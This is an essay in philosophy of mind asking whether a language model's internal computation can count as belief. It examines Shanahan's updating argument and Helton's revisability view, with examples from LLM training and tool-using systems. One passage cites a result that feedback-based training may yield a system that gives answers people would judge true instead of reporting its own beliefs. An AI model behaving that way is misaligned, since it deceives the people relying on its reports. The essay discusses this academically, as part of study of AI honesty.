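# Belief Without Updating or Conversation: Whether a Language Model's Internal Computation Can Count as Believing

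## What a belief is, and what a language model computes

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models and answer questions about geography, medicine and law correctly often enough that people say the models know things. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that is literally true. Some hold that a language model believes nothing, however accurate its answers, while others hold that it may contain inner states that function as beliefs do in people, whether or not it is talking to anyone.

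The dispute matters in practice because it bears on whether a language model can be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest AI system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world. A system without beliefs could still give accurate answers, but it could not be honest in this sense.

### Belief and its neighbours

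Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), a belief is roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be true. This attitude need not involve doubt, faith or reflection, so people who take it for granted that they have heads believe it.

Suppose that Ines filled the office coffee pot ten minutes ago, went back to her desk, and believes that the pot is full. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) write in *Belief* that philosophers usually identify such a state by its typical causes, its typical effects, and how it interacts with other mental states. Ines believes the pot is full because she saw the coffee reach the top. If she wants some, she will walk to the kitchen with a mug. If she learns that six people are coming to a meeting, she will conclude that nobody needs to brew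 more. Most philosophers also take beliefs to be more or less evidence-responsive, meaning that they change when the evidence changes. If Ines hears someone pouring the coffee down the sink, she should stop believing that the pot is full.

Knowledge is more than belief. If a colleague has emptied the pot without Ines noticing, she still believes that it is full, but she doesn't know it, because it isn't. On the traditional account, knowledge is true belief with good support, though philosophers have long argued about what else it requires. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) rejects as too simple the argument that language models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowing is a kind of believing. People can learn from a dictionary, and tracks in the snow carry information about which animals passed in the night,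 but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. A model might likewise contain information without knowing it, as a very elaborate dictionary would.

So carrying information is not enough for belief, and using it may not be enough either. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer the bacteria down into the low-oxygen water where they thrive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that such a magnet represents the direction of good water. But he denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, because they lack a connected set of such representational systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. He thought that how rich the set must be was a matter of terminology.

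Imagining and supposing also differ from believing. Hofweber and colleagues use the example of someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant when he isn't. Nothing is wrong with imagining this, but if he believed it, the belief would be defective simply because it is false, even if it made him more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers therefore say that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A person can also accept something for a practical purpose without believing it, as a scientist may build on a theory that she doubts is literally true.

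Belief, or something close to it, also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1. If Ines thinks the pot is three times as likely to be full as not, her credence that it is full is 0.75, and on the standard betting test she should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it is. A person can have a high credence in something without believing it. For example, someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open.

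Whether a system believes anything is also a different question from whether it is conscious. At any moment, a person isn't thinking about most of what she believes, and she keeps thousands of beliefs while she is asleep. Philosophers call these beliefs standing, and call a belief occurrent while she is actively thinking it. The more common theories of belief leave room for a believer that has no experiences, though some philosophers tie belief to experience. On Declan Smithies's contested theory, to believe something is to feel conviction or to be disposed to feel it, so a system that cannot feel anything cannot have beliefs.

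### Three theories of what believing is

Representationalists hold that Ines believes the pot is full because she has an inner representation with that content, and it plays the right role in her thinking. When someone asks whether there is coffee, she retrieves the representation and answers yes. When she wants a cup, the representation combines with her desire and leads her to go to the kitchen. Representationalists disagree about the format of such representations. Jerry Fodor thought they were sentences in an inner language, others think they are more like maps, and some have suggested they are patterns of activity spread across a network.

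Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and feel in ways that fit it. Schwitzgebel (2022) defends this view in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*. Suppose Ines would say yes if a colleague asked whether there was coffee, would infer that there was coffee in the building, and would be surprised to lift the pot and find it light. She then believes that the pot is full, whatever process in her head produces these dispositions. She can also fit the pattern partly, as a person can be partly extraverted. If she says that the pot is full but puts the kettle on anyway, she may be somewhere between believing and not believing.

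Interpretationists start from an observer trying to make sense of Ines. The observer can predict that she is about to carry a mug to the kitchen by attributing to her a desire for coffee and the belief that the pot is full. Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, pointed out that we could in principle predict her movements from physics, or from what her organs are for, but not in practice. On his view, to have the belief is to behave in a pattern that such attributions capture simply and fairly accurately. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would then have beliefs too. Where two incompatible interpretations work equally well, there may be no fact about which is right.

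The theories call for different investigations of a language model. A representationalist has to examine what happens inside the network. A dispositionalist has to know how the system would respond across many situations, and an interpretationist has to ask whether attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives. Philosophers disagree about whether a system's internal workings should determine whether it has beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that older writers counted thermostats and chess programs as believers only on strongly dispositional views, or in a borrowed sense, and that language models may qualify under more theories.

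### From a context to a probability

The core of a language model is a neural network, a long calculation organised in layers and governed by billions of numbers called weights. Its input is a stretch of text, the context, which software has split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Its output is a probability for every token that could come next:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

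Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example "New Orleans is in". The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "Orleans" picks up information from "New", and the vector for "in" picks up information from all four words. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network calculates the probability of each possible next token from the final token's vector alone, so anything relevant to the prediction must have reached that vector by then. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

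To produce more than one word, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. Within a single run, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. A correction at the end of a long context can therefore affect what the network computes from that point on, but it cannot change the vectors computed for earlier tokens.

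The weights come from training, in which a program repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually follow in a very large collection of text and adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. During use, the context changes, and so do the internal states, which are the patterns of values the network computes as it processes the context. Each new conversation starts from the same weights, with no memory of earlier ones. If a user tells a model on Monday that the coffee pot is broken, the network will have no trace of this in a new conversation on Tuesday unless someone puts the information back into the context or retrains the weights.

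A language model's weights correspond only loosely to a person's standing beliefs, and its internal states to occurrent ones. What a person learns usually becomes a standing belief, whereas what a model reads in a conversation doesn't change its weights.

A language model's output probabilities differ from credences. A probability of 0.9 for the token "Louisiana" is the probability of a word, while a credence of 0.9 that New Orleans is in Louisiana is a degree of belief about a city. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from output probabilities to credences, but *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey of the field, describes this step as a serious unsolved problem.

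### From the network to a chatbot

A network trained only to continue text is poor at conversation. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good replies and then on human judgements of which of its replies are better.

Hofweber and colleagues think this second stage could determine whether a language model has beliefs. A network trained only to continue text has internal states that are correct if they help to match the text, whether or not the text is true. Since truth is not their standard of correctness, these states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. Once human raters reward true answers, training selects internal states partly because they help the model answer truthfully, and those states can become beliefs. But raters can only reward what seems true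 to them, which weakens the argument. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training, because the system may learn to give the answers that people would judge to be true.

After all this training, the network still only takes in text and returns probabilities. On its own, it is a bare model. A dialogue system is a bare model plus software that turns its probabilities into a conversation. The software puts the user's message into a transcript, with markers showing whose turn it is, and passes the whole transcript to the network. It draws a token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the transcript and repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the turn. Then it displays the reply and waits. When the user answers, the software passes the longer transcript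 to the network. Many products add web search results or notes from earlier conversations, which typically reach the network as more context.

"The model" can mean the weights, the dialogue system, or an instance, which is one run of the weights with a particular context. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a copy of it on particular hardware. This entity is close to an instance, and Chalmers credits such entities with "quasi-beliefs".

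Conversation is only one use for a set of weights. Take the words "New Orleans is in" again. In a chat, a user has asked where the city is, and the reply so far consists of those four words. The software samples the next token, very probably "Louisiana", and displays it. An essay-scoring program can use the same weights to check a pupil's sentence, "New Orleans is in Texas", without generating any text. It looks up the probability of "Texas" after the first four words, finds that it is tiny and lowers the mark. A third program can run the list "Houston is in Texas, Memphis is in Tennessee, New Orleans is in" through the weights and copy the most likely next token into a spreadsheet.

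The surrounding text differs in the three cases, so the internal states differ too. But if the three programs supplied the same text, the network would carry out the same calculation for each, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the result is used. Researchers already use models without any chat. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers test a model's grasp of grammar by giving it "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is".

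Much of the doubt about belief in language models rests on two features of this arrangement, and Murray Shanahan's case against ascribing beliefs to them draws on both. First, the weights don't change while the model is in use, so whatever a user shows it can make a difference only through the context. This raises the question of whether a believer must be able to revise its beliefs, and whether such short-lived revision would be enough. Second, the network computes the same probabilities whether they end up in a reply, a mark or a spreadsheet, which raises the question of whether a believer must also mean to communicate.

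## Shanahan's case against ascribing beliefs to language models

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, thinks people should hesitate before saying that language models believe or know things. Shanahan (2022) illustrates this in *Talking About Large Language Models* with two short conversations. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model. BOT gives the same answer. Alice could reasonably say that both knew, but Shanahan doubts that "knew" means the same thing in the two cases.

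Bob understands that Alice has asked him a question, that she will hear his reply, and that it will affect what she believes. He can also check his answer by looking it up, asking somebody who knows the region, thinking it through, or arguing about it with friends. For some questions, he can go and see for himself.

BOT's software gives the network a script to continue, in which a user asks a clever AI agent where Einstein was born, the agent answers correctly, and Alice's question comes next. The script helps because answers rarely come right after questions in ordinary text, but often do in plays and film scripts, where one character asks and another replies.

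### The steps of the argument

Shanahan doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes to something like this:

1. A system has beliefs about the world we share only if it has a general ability to update its beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world.
2. A bare model only predicts which words are likely to follow other words. It has no access to anything outside the text against which it could measure them.
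3. So a bare model has no beliefs about the world.
4. BOT is a bare model plus a script and some software for taking turns, and these don't give it that access.
5. So BOT has no beliefs about the world either, in the full sense of the word.

None of these steps involves communicative intent, which is a speaker's aim to affect what a hearer thinks, partly by having the hearer recognise that aim. Shanahan does deny that BOT has communicative intent, since it doesn't know that a person is asking or that anyone will read the answer. (He cites the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller for this, who were writing about meaning.) But he makes this point before he discusses belief, which he introduces with the word "Moreover". He lists communicative intent and belief as two things that BOT lacks and doesn't derive either from the other. So a critic could agree that BOT isn't trying to tell Alice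 anything and still reject his conclusion about belief.

The updating condition in the first step applies to a system as a whole, and Shanahan says he is not talking about any specific belief. A father might never accept that his son is a thief, whatever the police show him. But he still changes his mind about other things, such as the weather and train times, so his conviction about his son can be a belief under Shanahan's condition. The philosopher Grace Helton defends a stricter view, on which the holder must be able to revise each belief, which makes the father a problem for her.

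Shanahan offers little argument for the updating condition. He calls the ability to update an essential part of being able to tell truth from falsehood, which he thinks belief in the fullest sense requires. Beyond that, he relies on the contrast between what Bob can do and what BOT can't. In a note, he distinguishes his argument from one by Donald Davidson, who questioned whether a creature without language could have beliefs. Shanahan asks the narrower question of what must be true of a system for a sentence it produces to reflect a belief. He doesn't directly ask whether a network could contain a belief that it never expresses in a sentence.

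### Does a model only predict words?

"It predicts the next token" accurately describes what the network outputs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still defines a language model this way, and treats how to apply one to specific tasks as a separate subject.

Shanahan thinks the description matters because it leaves out truth. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star". The first is about a real event, the second is about a character in a novel, and the third is part of a rhyme and makes no claim that anyone could know, but the network produces a likely continuation in every case. A model may know that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan says it would be a category mistake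 to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is.

The rhyme shows that predicting a word doesn't always require a belief about the world, but not that it never does. A geography teacher who sees "The country to the south of Rwanda is" will predict "Burundi" because she believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan needs a reason to think that nothing comparable happens inside the network, and the fact that the output is a prediction isn't one.

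Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, name Shanahan as a clear example of the view they oppose. They ask why someone who wants the most reductive description of a model should say that it predicts words, rather than that it only multiplies numbers. They answer that the multiplication has the function of predicting words because developers adjusted the weights to make the network better at that task. But developers then adjust the weights again to make the network better at answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning it acquires those functions too.

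Grzankowski, Downes and Forber use the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so now it really is a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its maker designed it to displace water, and there isn't much evidence that the company has since reformulated the basic product to lubricate better. They therefore say it is still just a water displacer. They think a chatbot is like Play-Doh, because its developers have reworked it for its new use.

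Shanahan had already responded to this kind of argument in his paper. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and the other half despises. After its first training, a network might complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult. After further training on human ratings, it might say "a well-known politician". Shanahan says the network is still modelling which words are likely to come next, but those words are now ones that raters would approve of. He adds that, with an absurd number of raters and an absurd amount of time, developers could in principle produce a comparable model from ratings alone. He concludes that the nature of the finished model matters more than how people made it.

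If he is right about that, the Play-Doh argument loses some of its force, because it depends on the history of the product. But so does any argument that a model can't have beliefs because developers trained it to predict text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), for example, argues that because models learn to predict tokens throughout training, any beliefs they have must be about statistical correlations between tokens. This doesn't follow, since natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet most human beliefs are not about leaving descendants. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that a person is a predictor of the next piece of sensory data in whatever sense an AI is a next-token predictor.

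Grzankowski, Downes and Forber have a second argument, which I think is better because it doesn't depend on history.

Suppose one system can answer questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact can't explain why the baseball system can list who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is hopeless on how to whisk an egg. To explain the difference, we have to mention what each network has learned about how words and sentences go together. So "it predicts the next token" isn't a full explanation of what a model does, but the example doesn't show that a fuller one must mention beliefs. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber leave open whether models grasp meaning at all.

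In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) challenge the claim that beliefs are superfluous because prediction already explains everything a model does. They argue that this reasoning works only if explanations based on prediction and belief compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the explanation without beliefs is better.

It's hard to see why the two kinds of explanation would compete. A neuroscientist can explain Bob's answer by describing his neurons, and most people don't conclude that Bob has no beliefs. Some philosophers think the two kinds of explanation compete even in people, but then the argument counts against Bob having beliefs as well as BOT. Next-token prediction is also a very broad task. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a network has to do something we can equally describe as solving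 a logic problem. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the name "Redescription Fallacy" for the inference that a system can't have some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction.

Even where the explanations do compete, the one without beliefs may not be better. It is simpler, but it fits any output, so it doesn't help predict what a model will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether ascribing beliefs does help. They inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and asked whether an observer could use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found that this worked for highly capable models, and that more capable models were generally more predictable. An interpretationist should take this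 as evidence of belief. Shanahan needn't, because a quantity can predict a model's answers even if the model has no way to check those answers against the world.

The word "only" is the weakest part of the prediction premise, but Shanahan can drop it. His argument still holds if a bare model does much more than predict, as long as the model has no access to the world and belief requires such access.

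### Mechanisms that emerge in training

Shanahan anticipates the objection that a network might learn to predict text by developing something like beliefs. Large enough networks can approximate any computable function, so training could in principle find such mechanisms if they were the best way to predict text. He replies that the mechanisms inside a bare model, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words it predicts. He allows that a model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

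A network trained to predict text could be sensitive to truth in one sense: it could respond differently to true and false sentences. People wrote much of the training text after finding out about the world, so true and false claims may well occur in different patterns, and a network that separated them might predict better. Experiments on a network's internal states could test whether it does this.

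Sensitivity could also mean responding when the world changes. If Burundi changed its name tomorrow, nothing in a bare model would change until someone gave it new text or new weights. Shanahan is right about this, but no mechanism in Bob's head is sensitive to the name of Burundi "in itself" either, since Bob would have to read the news or hear it from someone. Shanahan's reply to the emergence argument therefore depends on the updating condition, and it works only against a model that receives no new evidence.

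### Consulting Wikipedia

Shanahan then imagines a system whose software regularly consults Wikipedia and uses model editing, a technique for changing particular facts stored in the weights, to keep its answers accurate. If Wikipedia reported a new name for Burundi, the system would start using it. This looks very much like updating in response to evidence.

In the 2022 version, Shanahan concedes only that talk of beliefs becomes more compelling for the whole system. He argues that the language model at its core still predicts sequences and has no more contact with the world than before. When Alice checks Wikipedia, he says, she does more than update a model of word sequences in her head. The change reflects her nature as a language-using animal who shares a world with other language users.

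In the version of *Talking About Large Language Models* published in 2024, Shanahan adds the case of a system that consults outside sources during a conversation. He grants that this gives the system a form of access to external reality. He considers the word "belief" "a little less misleading" here, since one could expect the system to look for evidence and change its answer accordingly. He still maintains that humans are the natural home of talk about belief, because our expectations of one another come from a common evolutionary heritage.

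This last point goes beyond the updating condition, which the Wikipedia system seems to meet at least in part. If common ancestry were a strict requirement, no AI system could have beliefs, and Shanahan says he isn't arguing for that. The point makes more sense as a reason for caution. When Bob says he has changed his mind, we have a good idea of what else he will now say and do, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

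### The 2024 clarification

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (November 2024), Shanahan responds to readers who took him to mean that chatbots are just next-token predictors and so cannot have beliefs. He says that he never held this view and regrets some of his wording. He would now write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it. When he says that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model's output, even when it would be if a person said the same thing. He had already explained in a note to the 2022 paper that by "really" he didn't mean to invoke some deep metaphysical fact.

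Shanahan describes a series of systems for which the word "belief" requires progressively less caution. The first is the bare model, which he considers too passive to be described as having beliefs, because the word applies to creatures that behave. Next comes a simple chatbot, which at least does something, then systems that take in images, then systems that can retrieve web pages or run code, and finally systems with a body, either a robot or a character in a simulated world.

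That conclusion is more favorable than the one in Shanahan's original paper. He discussed SayCan, a robot system in which a language model scores possible actions for usefulness, such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill, while a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge which actions are feasible. He concluded that we should be "just as cautious" about systems with bodies as about systems without them. SayCan could do very little with language, which may explain the difference, but the two conclusions are hard to reconcile.

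According to *How To Think About Large Language Models*, Storrs-Fox's write-up of a talk in Oxford, Shanahan also proposed that chatbots role-play characters who have beliefs, without having beliefs themselves. The computer scientist Rahul Santhanam objected that role-playing may itself require beliefs and intentions. An actor playing Hamlet, for instance, has to know that Hamlet's father is dead in the play. The philosopher Anita Avramides asked exactly what these systems lack when it comes to participating in our world, because without an answer we can't tell whether a future system could have it.

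If the dispute is about how to use a word, how people actually use it should be relevant. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out that many people, including scientists who study language models, already describe them as knowing and believing things. They treat this usage as evidence of what "belief" means, though science could overturn it, as it overturned the everyday idea that kelp is a plant. They also suggest that a system could have a lean kind of belief, which meets the representationalist's conditions without everything else that comes with belief in humans. Shanahan could reply that early habits of speech are a poor guide, and he allows in his 2022 paper that the use of "believes" may shift once people have lived with these systems for longer. His advice about words also doesn't settle whether a bare model contains a state of this lean kind, though it does imply that calling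 such a state a belief takes the word far from its original use.

### Going to look at the pot

Shanahan illustrates the limits of a simple chatbot with the example of a pot on the other side of a room. A person asked whether the pot is full of water can walk over, look inside, and answer. He thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like this, in which someone finds something out and adjusts what she says and does. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't do any of this. If the user types that the pot is empty, the chatbot has no way of checking.

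By the end of 2025, companies had released systems on the higher rungs of the ladder. OpenAI's o3 could search the web and run code while working on an answer, so it could check which country lies south of Rwanda, as Alice did, but it couldn't find out from a website whether the pot was full. Google's Gemini Live could answer questions about what a phone's camera was showing, so it could check the pot, but only if somebody carried the phone to it. This limitation seems minor, since a person who can't walk can ask a friend to bring the pot over and still come to believe that it's full.

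Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool that can read files and run commands on a user's computer, comes closer than one might expect to meeting Shanahan's standard for belief. If a user asks whether a certain file is empty, Claude Code can open it, find four hundred lines of text, report this, and then leave that file alone when it deletes the empty ones. This is like the pot scene, with a file in place of the pot. Shanahan ranks such systems below robots, but it's hard to see what a robot's body would add to a belief about a file.

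Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in 2025, controls robots using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. A robot arm beside the pot could tip it towards the camera, and a mobile robot could in principle do the whole errand.

A camera isn't enough for a system to have beliefs, though. Shanahan worries that a system may label a picture "dog" because it contains a kennel, which often appears alongside dogs in its training images. Similarly, a robot might report that a pot is full because pots on stoves usually are. To test for this, someone could empty the pot while the robot isn't looking and ask it to check again. If it still says "full", it hasn't found out whether the pot is full.

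A system that passes such tests in many different situations would have a good claim to meet Shanahan's updating condition, at least for the things it can inspect. The bare model, considered alone, would still fail the condition, because the camera, the search tool and the software that connects them belong to the larger system. This does not settle whether the condition is correct. Shanahan mostly assumes that a believer must be able to update, whereas Helton argues for her stricter version.

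## Whether a belief must be open to revision

Shanahan's condition applies to a believer as a whole, so a father can meet it even if he will never accept that his son is a thief. Many philosophers instead ask whether each belief responds to evidence, but they disagree about what sort of response to require. Under stricter requirements, fewer stubborn people count as believing what they insist is true.

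### From "ought to" to "always does"

The weakest requirement is that a belief ought to change when its holder gets strong evidence against it. Paul Boghossian and Ralph Wedgwood, among others, think that beliefs are by nature subject to rules of rationality. A belief can be subject to a rule and still break it, so we can't infer from this requirement alone how believers behave.

A stricter view requires that a believer be able to revise each of her beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton defends it in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2020) and calls it the revisability view. Others require a strong inclination to revise. Helton lists Jonathan Adler, Tamar Gendler, David Velleman, and Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft among the supporters of this requirement, and Tim Bayne, Elisabeth Pacherie, Lisa Bortolotti and Eric Mandelbaum among its opponents. She adds that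 Davidson's and Dennett's theories imply that believers have some disposition to revise, though it's unclear how strong.

The strictest requirement would be that believers always revise their beliefs when the evidence goes against them. It would mean that nobody has ever believed anything against the evidence in front of them. Helton mentions this requirement but does not adopt it, and she names nobody who holds it.

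Being able to revise a belief is different from being inclined to revise it, just as someone who can swim but hates cold water is able to cross a lake but not inclined to. Helton sees a problem with requiring the inclination, because psychologists have found that people tend to keep their views despite evidence against them. If every belief had to come with a strong inclination to revise it, people might have very few beliefs. She requires only the ability, even if people seldom use it.

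### Helton's argument

Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If someone believes something and has sufficiently strong, undefeated evidence that it is false, she has a prima facie obligation of rationality to revise that belief.
2. If someone has a prima facie obligation of rationality to revise a mental state, she is able to revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
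3. So if someone believes something and has such evidence against it, she is able to revise that belief with the mechanisms and skills she already has.

Evidence is undefeated if nothing else the person knows cancels it. Learning that a newspaper story was a spoof, for example, would cancel the evidence the story provided. A prima facie obligation is one that other obligations can outweigh. Suppose a mother sees security footage of her daughter shoplifting, and the daughter denies it. Helton allows that morality might require the mother to believe her daughter. The mother would still have a rational obligation to change her mind, but the moral obligation would outweigh it.

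Helton concludes that a state isn't a belief if the person can't revise it in this way. It may be a supposition, a pretence or a thought that the person entertains without taking it to be true.

Several qualifications make the view less demanding than it sounds. A person can revise a belief by dropping it, suspending it or holding it less strongly. She needn't be able to do this at will, just as people can recognise a friend's voice or fall asleep without deciding to. She must be able to revise any one of her beliefs, but she needn't be able to revise them all at once. Janelle, for example, can swim a mile and can play the clarinet solo from *Rhapsody in Blue*, but she can't do both together. It doesn't matter how a person acquired the belief. If nothing could count as evidence against a belief, such as the belief that nothing is both round and square, it meets the requirement trivially,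 because there is no contrary evidence its holder could fail to respond to.

Helton claims only that revisability is necessary for belief. A state could be fully revisable and still not be a belief, for instance because it never guides action.

### Must a believer always have the obligation?

Ordinary judgement supports the first premise, which Helton calls the norm of revision. If you believe there is fruit on the kitchen table and then see an empty bowl, you should stop believing it. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, a draft she opened to comments at an online conference in 2015, Helton contrasts this kind of case with that of a woman at a dull philosophy talk who amuses herself with the thought that she rules Sweden. The woman has excellent evidence that she doesn't, but she doesn't have to revise the thought, because she doesn't believe it.

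William Alston objected that people can't have obligations about things they don't control, and that they don't control what they believe. Helton answers by comparing beliefs to emotions. A friend who has hurt you ought to feel remorse. If you found out that she was only pretending to, you might blame her, even though it's doubtful that anyone can feel remorse on demand. Helton thinks we blame people for whatever shows what they care about. Believing in astrology on poor evidence can show that someone cares too little about the truth.

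Animals raise a more awkward problem for Helton's argument. Carolina Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, agrees that believers must be able to revise their beliefs, but rejects the premise that they are obligated to. She thinks many animals have beliefs, and she doesn't think obligations apply to creatures that nobody could sensibly praise or blame. She says only that we can assess any belief for how rationally it responds to evidence. That weaker claim doesn't support Helton's conclusion, because a state can fall short of a standard even if its holder can't do better. The same difficulty would arise for a language model, since it's far from obvious that a model has obligations.

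### Does "ought" imply "can"?

The second premise is a version of an old principle in ethics, that nobody is obliged to do what she can't do. Helton supports it with the case of someone who can't read Mandarin. She isn't irrational if she looks at a Mandarin text and fails to correct a mistaken belief about its meaning. Although she could take lessons, only her present ability counts.

A person may have no obligation to reach a conclusion simply because she lacks the evidence. Helton therefore describes someone in the middle of a long mathematical proof who has everything she needs to reach the conclusion but is already working at the limit of her powers. Helton thinks she still has no obligation to reach it.

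Sharon Ryan offers a counterexample to the principle. Suppose you are so fond of a friend that you can't stop believing in her innocence, despite overwhelming evidence that she stole from you. Ryan says you still ought to stop. Helton agrees, but denies that you are unable to in her sense. To decide whether someone is able to revise a belief, Helton holds that person's mechanisms and skills fixed and lets their other mental states vary. Affection is one of those other states, so if you would revise your belief once your affection faded, you have the ability now, and the affection is preventing you from using it.

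On Helton's view, the father can believe that his son is innocent if love is all that stops him from accepting that the boy is a thief. But if he would stay convinced even after he stopped caring about the boy, because he lacks the mechanism for responding to the evidence, then he has no obligation to revise and therefore no belief.

This saves the principle, but only by counting people as able to revise a belief even if they never will. A father whose love never fades, for example, will never revise his belief but still counts as able to. Helton also explains the difference between mechanisms and mental states mainly through examples. Reading Mandarin is a skill and a bad mood is a state, but a lifelong distrust of the police is harder to classify.

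### Sheryl and the farmers' market

Helton herself describes the hardest case for her position. Sheryl learns from good sources that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. Then a small brain lesion leaves her unable to revise this one view, though her mind is otherwise intact. She reads on flyers that the market has moved to Sundays, her friends tell her so repeatedly, and she wanders into the market on a Sunday. She still tells anyone who asks that it's on Fridays, and every Friday she turns up with her bags and shopping list.

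It is natural to say that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays. Helton says that she doesn't. She replies that the things that make Sheryl look like a believer don't guarantee belief:

- Sheryl sincerely says that the market is on Fridays. But a man can sincerely insist that his husband is faithful while his sadness at each late night at the office shows that he believes otherwise.
- She acts on it. But someone who is pretending to be an elephant also acts on the pretence when she sways her arm like a trunk.
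- She reasons from it. But a geometry student can suppose that some triangle has four sides, and reason from that, in order to refute it.

Helton uses a novel, *Uncle Vampire*, to show that even the combination isn't enough. Its teenage heroine, Carolyn, says that her uncle is a vampire, acts on this in many different situations and draws conclusions from it. She eventually tells a therapist that he molests her. Helton thinks the vampire story is a far-reaching pretence, sustained by Carolyn's belief in the truth about her uncle. It would be very odd for one belief to sustain another that contradicts it.

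Carolyn may well be an exception to the rule that someone who asserts, acts on and reasons from a claim believes it. But Helton's main reason for thinking so doesn't carry over to Sheryl, because nothing suggests that Sheryl secretly believes the market is on Sundays. Some real cases that the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen proposes in his commentary on Helton's draft don't carry over to Sheryl either. Even trained physics teachers, when their minds are busy, fall back on an intuitive theory of motion that they know to be false. People with post-traumatic stress disorder can keep sensing danger in places they have ample evidence are safe. We hesitate to say that these people believe what the stuck state represents, but that may be because they also believe the opposite.

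Sheryl's case also exposes a gap in the argument. Helton reasons that since nobody is obliged to do what she can't, and Sheryl can't revise her view, the view isn't a belief. One could just as well conclude from the same principle that it is a belief and that the lesion has released her from the obligation to revise it. The philosopher Michael Bishop, who also commented on the draft, observes that philosophers normally use the principle this way, to excuse people. Helton can rule this out only if the norm of revision has no exceptions. She says that giving up the norm would cut belief off from rationality and make it a much less interesting category. But an exception for people with Sheryl's lesion would keep belief connected to rationality for nearly everyone else.

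### Bishop's twins and gamblers

Bishop also imagines a physical duplicate of Sheryl who has the same lesion but by luck never sees a flyer or hears the news from a friend. Under the wording in Helton's draft, the twin's state met the requirement for belief, because the twin never encountered evidence that the state failed to respond to. But the two women are exactly alike until Sheryl sees her first flyer. So either one of them has a belief that the other lacks, or Sheryl's belief disappears when she reads a flyer that doesn't change her mind.

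Helton answered that we should ask what would happen if evidence turned up, just as a glass can be breakable even if nobody ever drops it. On this reading, neither woman has the belief, and Sheryl stopped believing when the lesion occurred, though nobody, including Sheryl, could have noticed a difference until the evidence arrived.

In another of Bishop's examples, he bets on two propositions he believes, and then on a third because he sees that it follows from them. The third is so complicated that he can hold it in mind but can't revise it. His sister, who thinks faster, copies his bets and can revise all three. On Helton's view, she believes the third proposition and he doesn't, although they make the same bets.

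Helton accepts this. She says that both of them accept the third proposition, and that this acceptance, a broader attitude that includes belief, explains the bets. Bishop then asks what is left for belief to explain. Helton answers that a state's being a belief, rather than some other kind of acceptance, explains why it changes when evidence comes in. She concedes that it doesn't explain why people act as they do.

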